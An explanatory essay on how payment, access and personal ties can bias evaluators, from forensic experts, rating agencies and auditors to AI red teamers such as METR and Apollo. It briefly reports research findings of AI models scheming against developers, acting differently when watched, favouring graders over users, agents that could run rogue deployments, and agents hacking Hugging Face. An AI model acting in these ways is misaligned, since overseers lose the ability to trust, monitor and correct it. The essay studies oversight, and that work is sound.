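According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, researchers offered 118 experienced psychiatrists and psychologists a two-day workshop on the tests used to evaluate sexually violent offenders. In return, the experts agreed to do paid work for a state agency that was supposedly reviewing a large batch of cases. They came back weeks later, met a real attorney, and scored what they thought were their own cases, but everyone got the same four files. RSOL Wisconsin's *Psychologists' scoring of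 forensic tools depends on which side they believe* (2013), a summary on a campaign group's blog, says the experts also heard hints of future work if the consultation went well. Only four experts saw through the deception, and the researchers discarded their scores.

The PCL-R, the less standardized of the two scoring tools, is a checklist of psychopathic traits that asks evaluators to make judgments such as whether someone is "glib" or superficially charming. On three of the four cases, the prosecution's experts scored offenders about three points higher on it than the defense's experts, according to Pacific Standard. In nearly a third of the pairings between opposing experts, the gap was more than six points. A score of 30 or more usually marks an offender as dangerous, so six points can matter a good deal. Different experts normally score the same person within a few points, according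 to UVA Health, which is part of Murrie's university.

The effect was smaller on the Static-99R, which estimates the risk of reoffending largely from facts such as age and past convictions. The difference in its scores was statistically significant in only one of the four cases.

Field studies had already found similar gaps in real trials, but Neal explains that lawyers might have produced those gaps by hiring experts who already leaned their way. Random assignment rules out that explanation, so the first premise isn't necessary for bias, and an evaluator can lean toward a client that did nothing to select a sympathetic one.

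The experiment has limits as evidence about payment. Both groups expected to be paid, so the experiment tested the effect of working for one side rather than the effect of money. It also had no neutral group, so it can't show whether the prosecution's experts scored too high, the defense's too low, or both. Some experts showed no bias.

Later research is mixed. Otzipka and Volbert describe one team that produced the bias by giving mock experts letters stressing one side's position, and another that used similar letters but failed to produce it. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* summarizes a related study of child witness cases, in which the bias seemed more likely when the evidence was not blatantly flawed. That makes sense, because obvious flaws leave experts less room for judgment.

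Standardized scoring reduces the opportunity for bias but doesn't remove it. Otzipka and Volbert cite research showing that experts report and interpret Static-99R scores differently depending on which side usually hires them.

### When S&P began charging issuers

Rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. They once charged the investors who used the ratings. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds instead, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) used the four-year gap as a natural experiment and compared the ratings that the two agencies gave to the same corporate bonds.

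For bonds from 1971 to 1978, Moody's ratings were higher than S&P's while only Moody's charged issuers. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. Because both agencies were rating the same bonds, a general improvement in companies' finances can't explain the change.

The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that it lowered the interest rate on a bond by about a tenth of a percentage point, saving the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974, or more than $222,000 in 2010 money. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality, where the agency or the issuer had more to gain. If S&P had adopted a more generous method for unrelated reasons, the increase would probably have been more widespread.

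However, Moody's ratings can be wrong too, so the comparison shows that S&P became more generous but doesn't establish that it became less accurate. S&P might have been too harsh when investors were paying. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports preliminary evidence that investors' preferences can bias the ratings they pay for. Charging readers instead of the evaluated company may therefore replace one bias with another.

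Default rates are a better test of accuracy. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that companies with longer relationships with a rating agency had better ratings than otherwise similar companies, but didn't default any less often. If the agencies had learned that these companies were safer, fewer of them should have defaulted. The ratings advantage was also larger among companies with more reason to pressure the agency or manipulate the information they gave it.

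### Accommodation without intent

Moore and colleagues think that deliberate corruption is the exception among auditors and that unconscious bias is much more common. They call the process "moral seduction", meaning that professionals gradually give in to pressures they don't notice. The research they review finds that professionals are as vulnerable to this as anyone else.

An auditor's job may make the problem worse. In experiments, people hesitated to make a self-serving proposal but were more willing to approve one that somebody else had made. An auditor mostly approves or rejects accounts that the client has prepared. An AI evaluator who reviews a developer's own risk report is in a similar position, while a red teamer who designs attacks from scratch is less exposed to this particular pressure.

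Small concessions to a client can also lead to larger ones. Moore and colleagues hypothesize that this is how the accounting firm Arthur Andersen came to approve the books of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. They imagine an auditor who lets a borderline accounting practice pass in the first year. In the second year the client goes slightly over the line, and objecting would mean admitting that the earlier decision was questionable. In the third year the auditor approves a clear violation and hopes the client will fix it, and by the fourth the two are covering it up together. A red teamer who tests each new version of a model could easily face the same pressure when they find a failure that they dismissed as minor in the previous version.

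The bias need not involve fees either. *Ethical Dilemmas in Auditing* gave eighty experienced auditors a hypothetical case and found them reluctant to issue a warning about a struggling client, for fear of pushing it into bankruptcy. The study interprets this reluctance as unintentional, though a hypothetical case is better evidence that auditors hesitate than of whether they know why.

If most bias is unconscious, investigators will rarely find proof of it in a particular case. When American regulators held hearings on auditor independence in 2000, they looked for an email or memo that would show deliberate corruption. Industry lobbyists replied that no evidence showed consulting work had tainted even one audit. Moore and colleagues answer that an auditor with no corrupt intent would never write such a memo. They have a point, but it also means that individual cases can hardly count against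 their theory, so experiments such as Murrie's are especially useful.

### When reputation keeps evaluators honest

The standard reply is that evaluators need credibility to stay in business. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness of issuer-paid* summarizes this argument for the case of rating agencies: they depend so heavily on investors' trust that no fee could be worth the risk of losing it. On this view, a lenient evaluator would soon lose its clients, because a clean report that nobody believes is worthless to them too.

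Whether reputation deters leniency depends on the amounts at stake. Suppose leniency keeps a client worth g to the evaluator, readers have a chance q of discovering it, and discovery would cost the evaluator L in lost business. Leniency then pays whenever g is greater than qL. If the client is worth $1 million and discovery would cost $20 million, reputation deters leniency only if the chance of discovery is above 5%. Reputation protects readers best when evaluators have a lot of other business to lose and readers are likely to discover leniency.

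Large firms should do better on the first count, and Duflo and colleagues agree that markets with only a few evaluators give stronger incentives for accuracy. But they add that recent American history suggests this isn't enough without oversight, and Moore and colleagues found the research on firm size inconclusive. One reason may be that individuals within a firm make its decisions. A partner whose career depends on one large account can gain a lot by keeping it, while colleagues bear most of the loss if the firm's reputation collapses.

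Regulators can also discover an auditor's misconduct late. They found that Arthur Andersen had conspired to hide accurate accounting data at Waste Management, which overstated its earnings by $1.43 billion over five years. Andersen still audited Enron until Enron collapsed. Andersen had an internal group to uphold its standards, but the firm's leaders overruled the group's recommendations on Enron.

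Readers can detect some leniency. Mählmann found that investors demanded a discount on bonds from companies with long rating relationships, so they apparently detected some of the inflation in the ratings. CLS Blue Sky Blog reports that client-driven bias was weaker when the rated company had more sophisticated investors. In Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, but false reporting was still widespread.

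Concern for reputation also does little to prevent unconscious bias, because evaluators who believe their reports are accurate don't think they are putting their reputation at risk. It could still lead a firm's managers to check their staff's work, if the managers think the staff might be biased.

AI evaluators have a small and fairly expert readership, which should make leniency harder to hide, but their errors are often harder to prove than a credit rating agency's. A bond default is public and dated, and anyone can look up the earlier rating. If somebody breaks a model's safeguards six months after release, the evaluator can often say that the attack was outside the agreed scope or that there wasn't time to try it. Some failures that a red team missed may never come to light, in which case they don't harm its reputation.

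## Contractors paid by AI developers

AI developers pay outside testers with fees, credits for running their models, or both. OpenAI uses all of these arrangements and offers compensation to every third-party assessor it works with, though some decline it as a matter of policy, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Credits are probably a weaker inducement than cash, because they mostly cover the cost of the testing itself.

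Some of these assessors run their own tests on a model before release, and others review OpenAI's methods. OpenAI also recruits subject experts, who try a model on tasks from their field and fill in surveys about how it did. OpenAI distinguishes this work from red teaming, which attacks specific safeguards, but the experts have much the same incentives as red teamers.

In one exercise, a panel of experts worked through biological scenarios they had invented, using a version of the model that answers any request, however harmful. They then scored how much the model would help a novice and an expert like themselves. Those scores depend heavily on judgment. Judgment left more room for bias among Murrie's forensic experts, so a panel like this is probably more prone to bias than a fixed test.

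Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, its staff retrained a copy to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat that work, so OpenAI asked assessors to critique it instead. OpenAI changed the final procedure in response to some of their recommendations. It also recorded which ones it had adopted and gave reasons for rejecting the others, so readers can see where the assessors and the company disagreed.

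Under OpenAI's rules, "No payment is ever contingent on the results" of an assessment. This rules out a bonus for a clean report. But OpenAI could still deny the next contract to a tester who files an unwelcome report, so testers who want repeat business may have an incentive to soften their findings. The Gujarat pollution trial combined a flat fee with random assignment and repeat checks, whereas OpenAI chooses its own assessors.

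### What testers may publish

Testers sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI has published excerpts from some of its contracts. In one excerpt, the tester may use the work for noncommercial research and publication only with OpenAI's prior written approval. Confidential information includes the tester's own work product, the terms of the agreement, and the output of any model OpenAI hasn't released by the proposed publication date. In another excerpt, the duty of confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, so the terms of a particular contract may differ.

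The approval clause matters more for bias than the fee in one respect, because it gives the developer direct influence over the reporting rate. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, which are both reasonable grounds. But a disagreement over whether a vague answer about a pathogen counts as a failure can easily become a dispute about accuracy, and the developer can then withhold approval.

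Confidential contract terms also make the conflict harder to measure. Without permission to disclose them, a tester can't tell readers how large its fee was or what share of its income came from the developer.

Evaluators who decline payment can still face these restrictions. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its post on the model GPT-5.6 Sol, although METR takes no payment for such work. A reform that changed only who pays would leave developers with the power to approve evaluators' publications.

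### Anthropic and Accenture

Anthropic's agreement with Accenture, announced on September 18, 2026, involves much larger sums. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. Its staff will red-team Anthropic's models, test their safeguards and run alignment assessments, which examine whether a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic said each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of evaluation. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic and Accenture to partner in frontier AI models evaluation* (2026), a repost of a Reuters report, describes the companies as "committing" the money, which is stronger than Anthropic's wording.

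Half of the $2 billion is Accenture's own investment, so the total is not Accenture's fee and can't be used to work out what Anthropic will pay for each evaluation. The investment could make Accenture more eager to please developers. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, and a firm that spends $1 billion preparing to evaluate them would struggle to recoup that money if it alienated many of them. However, Ya Libnan reports that both companies plan to work with other partners, which should make each less dependent on the other.

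Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly. The company acknowledges that the money ought to come from pooled or government sources, but says it is going ahead because neither exists yet. This is a fair account of the present difficulty, and Anthropic deserves some credit for volunteering it. But Anthropic also had a choice of evaluators, and it picked one with which it already had extensive business.

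Anthropic (2025) had announced a major expansion of that business the previous December. Anthropic and Accenture formed a business group together, planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Anthropic's model Claude, and prepared a joint product for corporate clients. Accenture also became what Anthropic called a premier partner for Claude Code, its programming tool, with access for tens of thousands of developers. According to Stanciuc, Accenture had the largest Claude Code deployment of any Anthropic customer by September 2026.

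Accenture is evaluating a product that it uses and helps to sell. If its evaluators reported a serious flaw in Claude, its consultants would have to explain the finding to clients they had encouraged to adopt Claude. Accounting firms that sold other services to their audit clients had a similar problem.

Anthropic says that evaluators should not be financially or operationally dependent on the company they evaluate. Accenture, a very large consultancy, would survive losing Anthropic as a client. The loss might hurt the people who run the partnership, though, and they have more influence over a report than the firm's shareholders do. Operational dependence is harder to judge when tens of thousands of a firm's programmers may be using the developer's tool.

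Accenture also has reasons to be strict, because it puts Claude into its clients' businesses and would share the blame if something went wrong there. It therefore has an interest in finding failures that would affect corporate customers, though perhaps less in telling the public about them, since a private warning to Anthropic would protect both the clients and the partnership. The commercial tie might therefore reduce the number of failures Accenture reports publicly more than the number it finds.

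### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 16, 2026) names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four organizations that would work inside the company. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought the program fell far short of what Sam Altman had promised in September.

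Not all four assessors take payment from OpenAI. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that neither the nonprofit nor its staff will accept payment, though OpenAI will cover computing costs and supply devices and a workspace. METR also accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but developers have given it access and tokens, the units they use to measure model use. It is less clear whether Apollo and Goodfire accepted fees. OpenAI's stated policy is to offer all its assessors compensation, so both probably had the option.

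Apollo has six people working at OpenAI for four months. They are investigating whether models try to subvert the controls that their developers place on them or on their successors. As described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the team will examine four things:

- whether training rewards subversion
- whether tests can provoke it
- whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally
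- whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it

Apollo will publish two reports under terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may explain how any redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess those conclusions.

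This rule is better than a general right of approval, but it will be hard to enforce in borderline cases. Evidence of a serious problem in a model's training will nearly always include confidential details of that training. OpenAI could then have two reasons to want the same paragraph removed, protecting those details and avoiding embarrassment, and Apollo would have no way to tell which had prompted the request.

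Apollo also can't publish what OpenAI's staff tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that the team had ignored a warning from its monitoring system, Apollo would have to find the warning in the records it can see or ask OpenAI to confirm the story. The requirement guards against publishing gossip or honest misunderstandings, but it also gives OpenAI a say over the kind of evidence that outsiders most need from insiders.

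If OpenAI declines to attest to a statement, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers would still have to guess why OpenAI refused. The statement might be damaging or false, or it might reveal a trade secret.

Goodfire's researchers specialize in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. According to OpenAI's description, quoted by Mowshowitz, they will use Goodfire's software to monitor and debug training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns as the work goes on. Mowshowitz thinks this "seems a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI", and that seems right. The work may well make the models safer, but a report meant mainly for the developer's engineers gives the public little independent assurance.

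Goodfire's financial ties also create conflicting incentives. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Owners who hoped for another offer would have a reason to keep OpenAI happy, though the refusal suggests that Goodfire is not desperate to sell. Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, invested in Goodfire's $50 million funding round in 2025 and might benefit from bad news about OpenAI. There is no reason to expect the two interests to cancel out, because they could affect different people and decisions.

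OpenAI's protocols for the program cover conflict disclosures and "cool off periods", which usually means delays before someone may move between an evaluator and its client. Disclosure would help readers most in a case like Goodfire's, where they would otherwise have to piece the interests together from news reports.

### Testers who sell the remedy

A security company may test a model, publish the failures it finds, and sell a filter or monitoring system marketed as preventing them. Its incentive is roughly the opposite of the contractor's, since alarming results bring in more customers than a clean report.

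A red-teaming company that also sells a safety product seldom needs to invent a failure, because a determined tester can usually find a real one. It has more freedom to decide how serious the failure is and how widely to publicize it. It may also look mainly for failures that its product can fix. A firm that sells a filter for harmful requests has little reason to investigate a problem that no filter would catch, even if it is worse.

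Apollo Research has a version of this interest. Its website has a section on monitoring, and the page announcing its work at OpenAI advertises Apollo's own tool, Watcher. One question in that work is whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind a model's attempts at subversion. If Apollo concluded that existing safeguards would often miss that reasoning, the finding would also strengthen the case for better monitoring tools.

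None of this shows that Apollo has exaggerated anything, and its concern about models that deceive their developers could equally explain why it built the tool. But Apollo may have incentives both to understate problems to get more work from OpenAI and to overstate them to sell monitoring. Outsiders can't work out the net effect from a list of Apollo's interests, but they can check whether a report includes enough detail for someone who doesn't sell a remedy to reproduce the failure.

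### Bad news from paid testers

Testers whom OpenAI offers to pay have published results that it might have preferred not to see. Apollo Research's report on OpenAI's o1 model, which OpenAI lists among the outside work published after the company reviewed it, found that o1 was capable of scheming against its developers. In later joint research, Apollo and OpenAI showed that a model's awareness of being watched affects how it behaves. They also found that over the course of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well, models can increasingly favor the grader's preferences over users' requests, or even over the stated wishes of OpenAI's leadership.

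These examples count against the simple view that developers pay for reassurance and get it, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. OpenAI doesn't identify which assessors accept its money, so some of the findings may come from unpaid testers. OpenAI's own safety researchers took part in the joint studies and presumably wanted to know the answers. Every report on the list also passed OpenAI's review, so readers can't tell from the list how many findings didn't pass or how much drafts changed during review.

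Apollo has since complained about the terms of the current project. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), published less than three weeks after the project was announced, reports that OpenAI had narrowed the work. The limits could leave Apollo unable to say whether models might act against users or whether safeguards would detect it. A contractor that only wanted to please its client would probably not have said so in public. Apollo's contract allowed it to describe the limits on its work, which suggests that this right is worth negotiating for.

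The conflicts of interest in these cases are well documented, but nobody has shown that anyone changed a finding because of money. This is partly because drafts and negotiations are confidential. Comparing OpenAI's paid and unpaid assessors would also reveal little about the effect of payment, because the four are investigating different questions.

The lack of a proven case is therefore only weak evidence that paid testers are reliable. A repeat check like those in Gujarat would require a second red team with the same access to the same version of the model, and the developer would have to agree to grant that access.

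## Unpaid evaluators who depend on access

An evaluator that refuses a developer's money may still need the developer's continued consent to see its models and internal information. This need is called access dependence. A private evaluator usually has no legal right to see either, so the developer can end the relationship at any time, and the evaluator can't begin another study without the developer's agreement.

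In one respect, control over access gives a developer more influence over an evaluator than a fee would. An accounting firm that loses a client can look for another, but only Anthropic can show an evaluator how Anthropic trains its models. An evaluator that falls out with two of the leading companies loses access to much of what it studies.

The incentive to keep access affects even an evaluator who cares only about public safety. Suppose the evaluator and the company disagree about one paragraph of a draft, and the evaluator thinks that insisting on it would raise its chance of losing access by five percentage points. It should insist only if publishing the paragraph does more good than 5% of what it could achieve with future access. A report's main conclusion will easily pass that test, but a minor, embarrassing detail often won't. If evaluators reason this way, dependence on access will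 mostly remove small unflattering findings and leave the main conclusions intact. The evaluator may believe, perhaps correctly, that each concession serves the public.

METR is the best case to study because it takes no money from AI companies and discloses an unusual amount about its relations with them. Its funding comes mainly from donations by foundations and individuals, and it can't accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it has little need for developers' fees. But it uses a large amount of free model time from developers, and much of its work depends on models and records that only they can provide.

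### Concessions in the Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, examined whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could have started small rogue deployments but couldn't have made them highly robust. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the reasoning the model writes out before it answers, and told METR how it used and monitored its agents. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

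According to the same report, METR's need for good relations with the companies affected the work. METR let any company withdraw silently at any point before approving the use of its information. If a fifth company had joined and then withdrawn after reading an unfavorable draft, the public would not have known. This rule has much the same effect as letting a developer commission several reports and publish only the most favorable one.

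METR also let companies redact or anonymize non-public information about themselves, and set a "relatively high bar" for contesting their redactions. It told readers about a redaction only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Some details that supported its key claims were therefore removed without notice.

In some cases METR left out an unflattering claim because it was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the core assessment. A disinterested evaluator would probably have cut some of those claims too, so not every omission counts as bias. But METR gives the omissions as an example of how its relationships influenced its judgment, and it doesn't mention cutting flattering claims for the same reasons. If an evaluator applies this standard only to unflattering claims, its report will favor the developer even if each cut is reasonable.

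METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. This protected the companies from embarrassment, but it made METR's fairness harder to check. With a side-by-side comparison, outsiders could at least have asked whether METR was gentler with the company it was closest to.

METR writes, "We stand by our claims and conclusions even in light of these considerations." That may well be right, since the redactions and omissions it describes mostly concern details rather than the main findings, as we would expect when an evaluator depends on access. METR's account is the most direct evidence available that access shaped what an AI evaluator reported. But it is a self-report, so it covers only the effects METR noticed, and it doesn't give the number of claims or details METR dropped.

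The terms were still better than some METR had accepted before, which required it to submit certain evaluation reports to companies for approval. This time the companies received a draft of the public report a week before publication as a courtesy, and METR made only minor edits in response.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR got much deeper access for its study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work ran from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. Anthropic also gave METR free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyze the data.

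*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR couldn't freely explore Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR never asked to try the unreleased models, and that the access it did get exceeded its expectations, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion on the question. Cancelling a check limits access and doesn't in itself bias the evaluator, but an evaluator could learn from a few such cancellations which questions are unwelcome.

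METR could still publish its main estimate. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the increase. It could also publish an analysis of benchmark scores, which found that improvement was about 1.9 times as fast, or 1.1 to 2.9 times under other assumptions.

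According to Bot Mutiny, METR could not describe key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, or details of bottlenecks and forecasts. These and other redactions removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and METR wrote that the public had to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal. Brinsa reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get the report at all.

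METR acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. It criticized the redactions anyway, but outsiders cannot tell whether it would have been harsher if its access had not been at stake.

Deeper access can leave an evaluator less able to show its evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication and redact any part of the review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed some wording but none of their conclusions. Even an unused veto can do harm, though, because reviewers know about it while they write. This review relied entirely on a report that Anthropic had written, so it probably contained few secrets that Anthropic hadn't already considered disclosing. The eleven-week study gave METR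 far more to report, so there was far more for Anthropic to remove, even though it no longer had a veto.

### The disagreement over Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration in AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the threshold has two parts. Anthropic must observe or expect improvement in its models' overall capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. AI must also be a plausible cause of the faster improvement, rather than, for example, faster growth in computing power.

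In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR read the private version, which was less definite. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report, so it thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

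METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models in mid-July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR disagreed publicly even though it needed Anthropic's permission and could see the evidence only because the company had given it access.

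In May, METR (2026) had already criticized the same section of Anthropic's February report, writing that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, it objected to the small sample and the framing of a staff survey on which Anthropic relied. By August, Anthropic had given METR access for the eleven-week study. Drug companies reacted differently to Robert Winkle, cancelling his research contracts. METR's case alone can't show that criticism is generally safe, and an evaluator who merely fears losing access may still hold back.

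METR has also found failures through red teaming in the strict sense. In March 2026 it reported that a staff member had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents and had discovered several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported similar results from a similar exercise at OpenAI, carried out with a Redwood Research employee. These reports show that an evaluator dependent on access can find and publish real flaws. They are weaker evidence that it would do the same for flaws a company would rather leave alone, because developers have their own reasons to want holes in their monitoring fixed.

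The threshold finding deserves only limited extra weight because it went only partly against METR's interest. It contradicted Anthropic's public position, but it also supported METR's warnings that people could lose control of AI. The disagreement had also become fairly small by the time METR published its view. Anthropic's chief executive was already warning that AI had begun to speed up AI research, and Cotra notes that in early November the company told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

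On the other hand, the METR team doesn't seem to have found what it was hoping or expecting to find. Mowshowitz reports that the team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that METR's Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Cotra also works at METR but didn't take part in the study or see the unredacted report. Cotra's personal view was that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already, which is stronger than METR's "plausible". METR may have softened its official wording for Anthropic's sake, or the people who had seen the private evidence may have been less sure than Cotra.

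### Jobs, personal ties and donors

Evaluators may hope to work for the company they are studying. AI companies need people with the same skills and can usually pay much more than a nonprofit, so an evaluator might avoid offending a likely future employer even without thinking about access. One member of METR's team at Anthropic had discussed a job there, received an offer and declined it. According to Bot Mutiny, METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. A reviewer can catch slanted analysis but is less likely to notice a question that the person never asked.

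People also move from developers to evaluators. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee recently left to join METR. Such a recruit knows where their former company's problems are likely to be, but may also have friends there whose work they now have to criticize.

Evaluators can become friends with a developer's employees without taking a job there. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR added that it worked from Constellation, a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. Embedded evaluators work even closer to the developer's staff, and the METR team at Anthropic has desks in the company's offices. Evaluators may find it harder to write that a friend's safety work is poor, and the two groups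 may come to share assumptions that an outsider would question.

Family ties became an issue after METR investigated how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety expert who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson told Curi that Christiano joined after the investigation ended. By that account, he was not on the board during the work, but it is unclear whether anyone had discussed the appointment by then. No evidence has emerged that the marriage changed any finding.

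Donations can tie an evaluator to a developer even when the two have no contract. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 32% of the nonprofit's revenue in 2025 came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and another 6% from those of OpenAI employees. All of it came as unrestricted donations, and Transluce refuses any funding that would give a donor editorial control. But an organization that gets nearly a third of its income from one company's staff has a reason to avoid upsetting them, even if none of them asks for anything.

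METR's ban on donations from employees blocks direct gifts but not indirect funding. Gyges traces one such route through Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI nonprofits whose main backers are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient funded a program at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and that program gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects a tacit understanding that the money would end up at METR, but concedes there is no proof.

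Even where donors have influence, its direction is hard to predict. Someone who owns shares in Anthropic might prefer good news about Anthropic and bad news about OpenAI. But many of the same donors give to evaluators because they think AI could be catastrophic, so they might welcome alarming findings about any company.

### The dispute over METR's independence

Gyges answers the question in the essay's title with a flat no. Gyges argues that if METR's staff had to meet the legal standard for accountants, METR would probably have to stop assessing Anthropic, because the law would generally find a conflict of interest if an accountant had lived with or dated the people under audit. Gyges also objects that free model use is worth money, that about 35 employees can't keep track of a company with thousands, and that Anthropic can dismiss METR if it becomes difficult.

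A shortage of staff would limit what METR finds whatever its ties to developers, so it is a problem of capacity rather than bias. The free model use matters less than its price suggests, since METR can't sell it and uses it for research, though a developer could still withdraw it. The objection about eviction is harder to answer, because METR's only power is to publish and it needs Anthropic's consent to learn anything worth publishing. Gyges goes well beyond this evidence in accusing Anthropic's chief executive of lying to sabotage regulation, since the existence of ties isn't evidence of intent. The essay appeared in September, before METR published its disagreement over the threshold. That disagreement makes it harder to argue that METR can't be a check at all.

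In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) questions the independence of the AI Evaluator Forum, the group behind the open letter on embedded evaluators. Many of its twelve member organizations share donors and staff with AI companies and with charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use money and evidence to do the most good. The head of one member, Guidelight, previously advised OpenAI and ran the AI program of a philanthropic fund. Bak-Coleman compares this to oil companies' investors funding the charities that set up the oil industry's "independent" inspectors.

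Bak-Coleman's test comes from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, and it is whether a reasonable outsider who read the full details of a conflict would trust the assessment materially less. An evaluator can fail this test even if it never changed its findings. Shared donors and former employers are good evidence of how much the public is likely to trust an evaluator, but they only weakly suggest that any particular report is wrong.

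METR's defenders first point out that companies don't pay it. This removes the incentive to win a larger contract but leaves all the incentives that come from access. Disclosure is a better defense than it may seem. Critics know about METR's social ties, its free model use and the job offer largely because METR published them, and an evaluator trying to hide its conflicts would be unlikely to describe the unflattering claims it left out. But readers who learn that an evaluator shares an office with the company's staff still can't tell how much to discount its report.

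Another reply is that there are few potential evaluators. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the leading companies are well suited to evaluating models. Excluding everyone with a former colleague at a developer would rule out many of the people most likely to find a subtle problem. But the pool may be somewhat larger than this suggests. Booz Allen, a defense and technology contractor, evaluates AI systems for its clients, and some White House officials and AI executives would prefer evaluators from outside the present circle.

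The best argument for tolerating evaluators' dependence on access is that some important facts exist only inside the companies. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious users or is commercially sensitive. In METR's study, adding recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times. Mowshowitz observes that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace of progress hadn't changed apart from one jump.

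Suppose an outsider with no ties to the developer finds half of a system's failures and reports all of them, while an insider finds 90% but withholds some to protect its access. The public learns more from the insider if it reports more than 56% of what it finds. Nobody has measured what share of failures METR finds or what share of those it reports, but its account of the Frontier Risk Report suggests that access affects minor findings more than major ones. If so, the insider would usually be the better choice.

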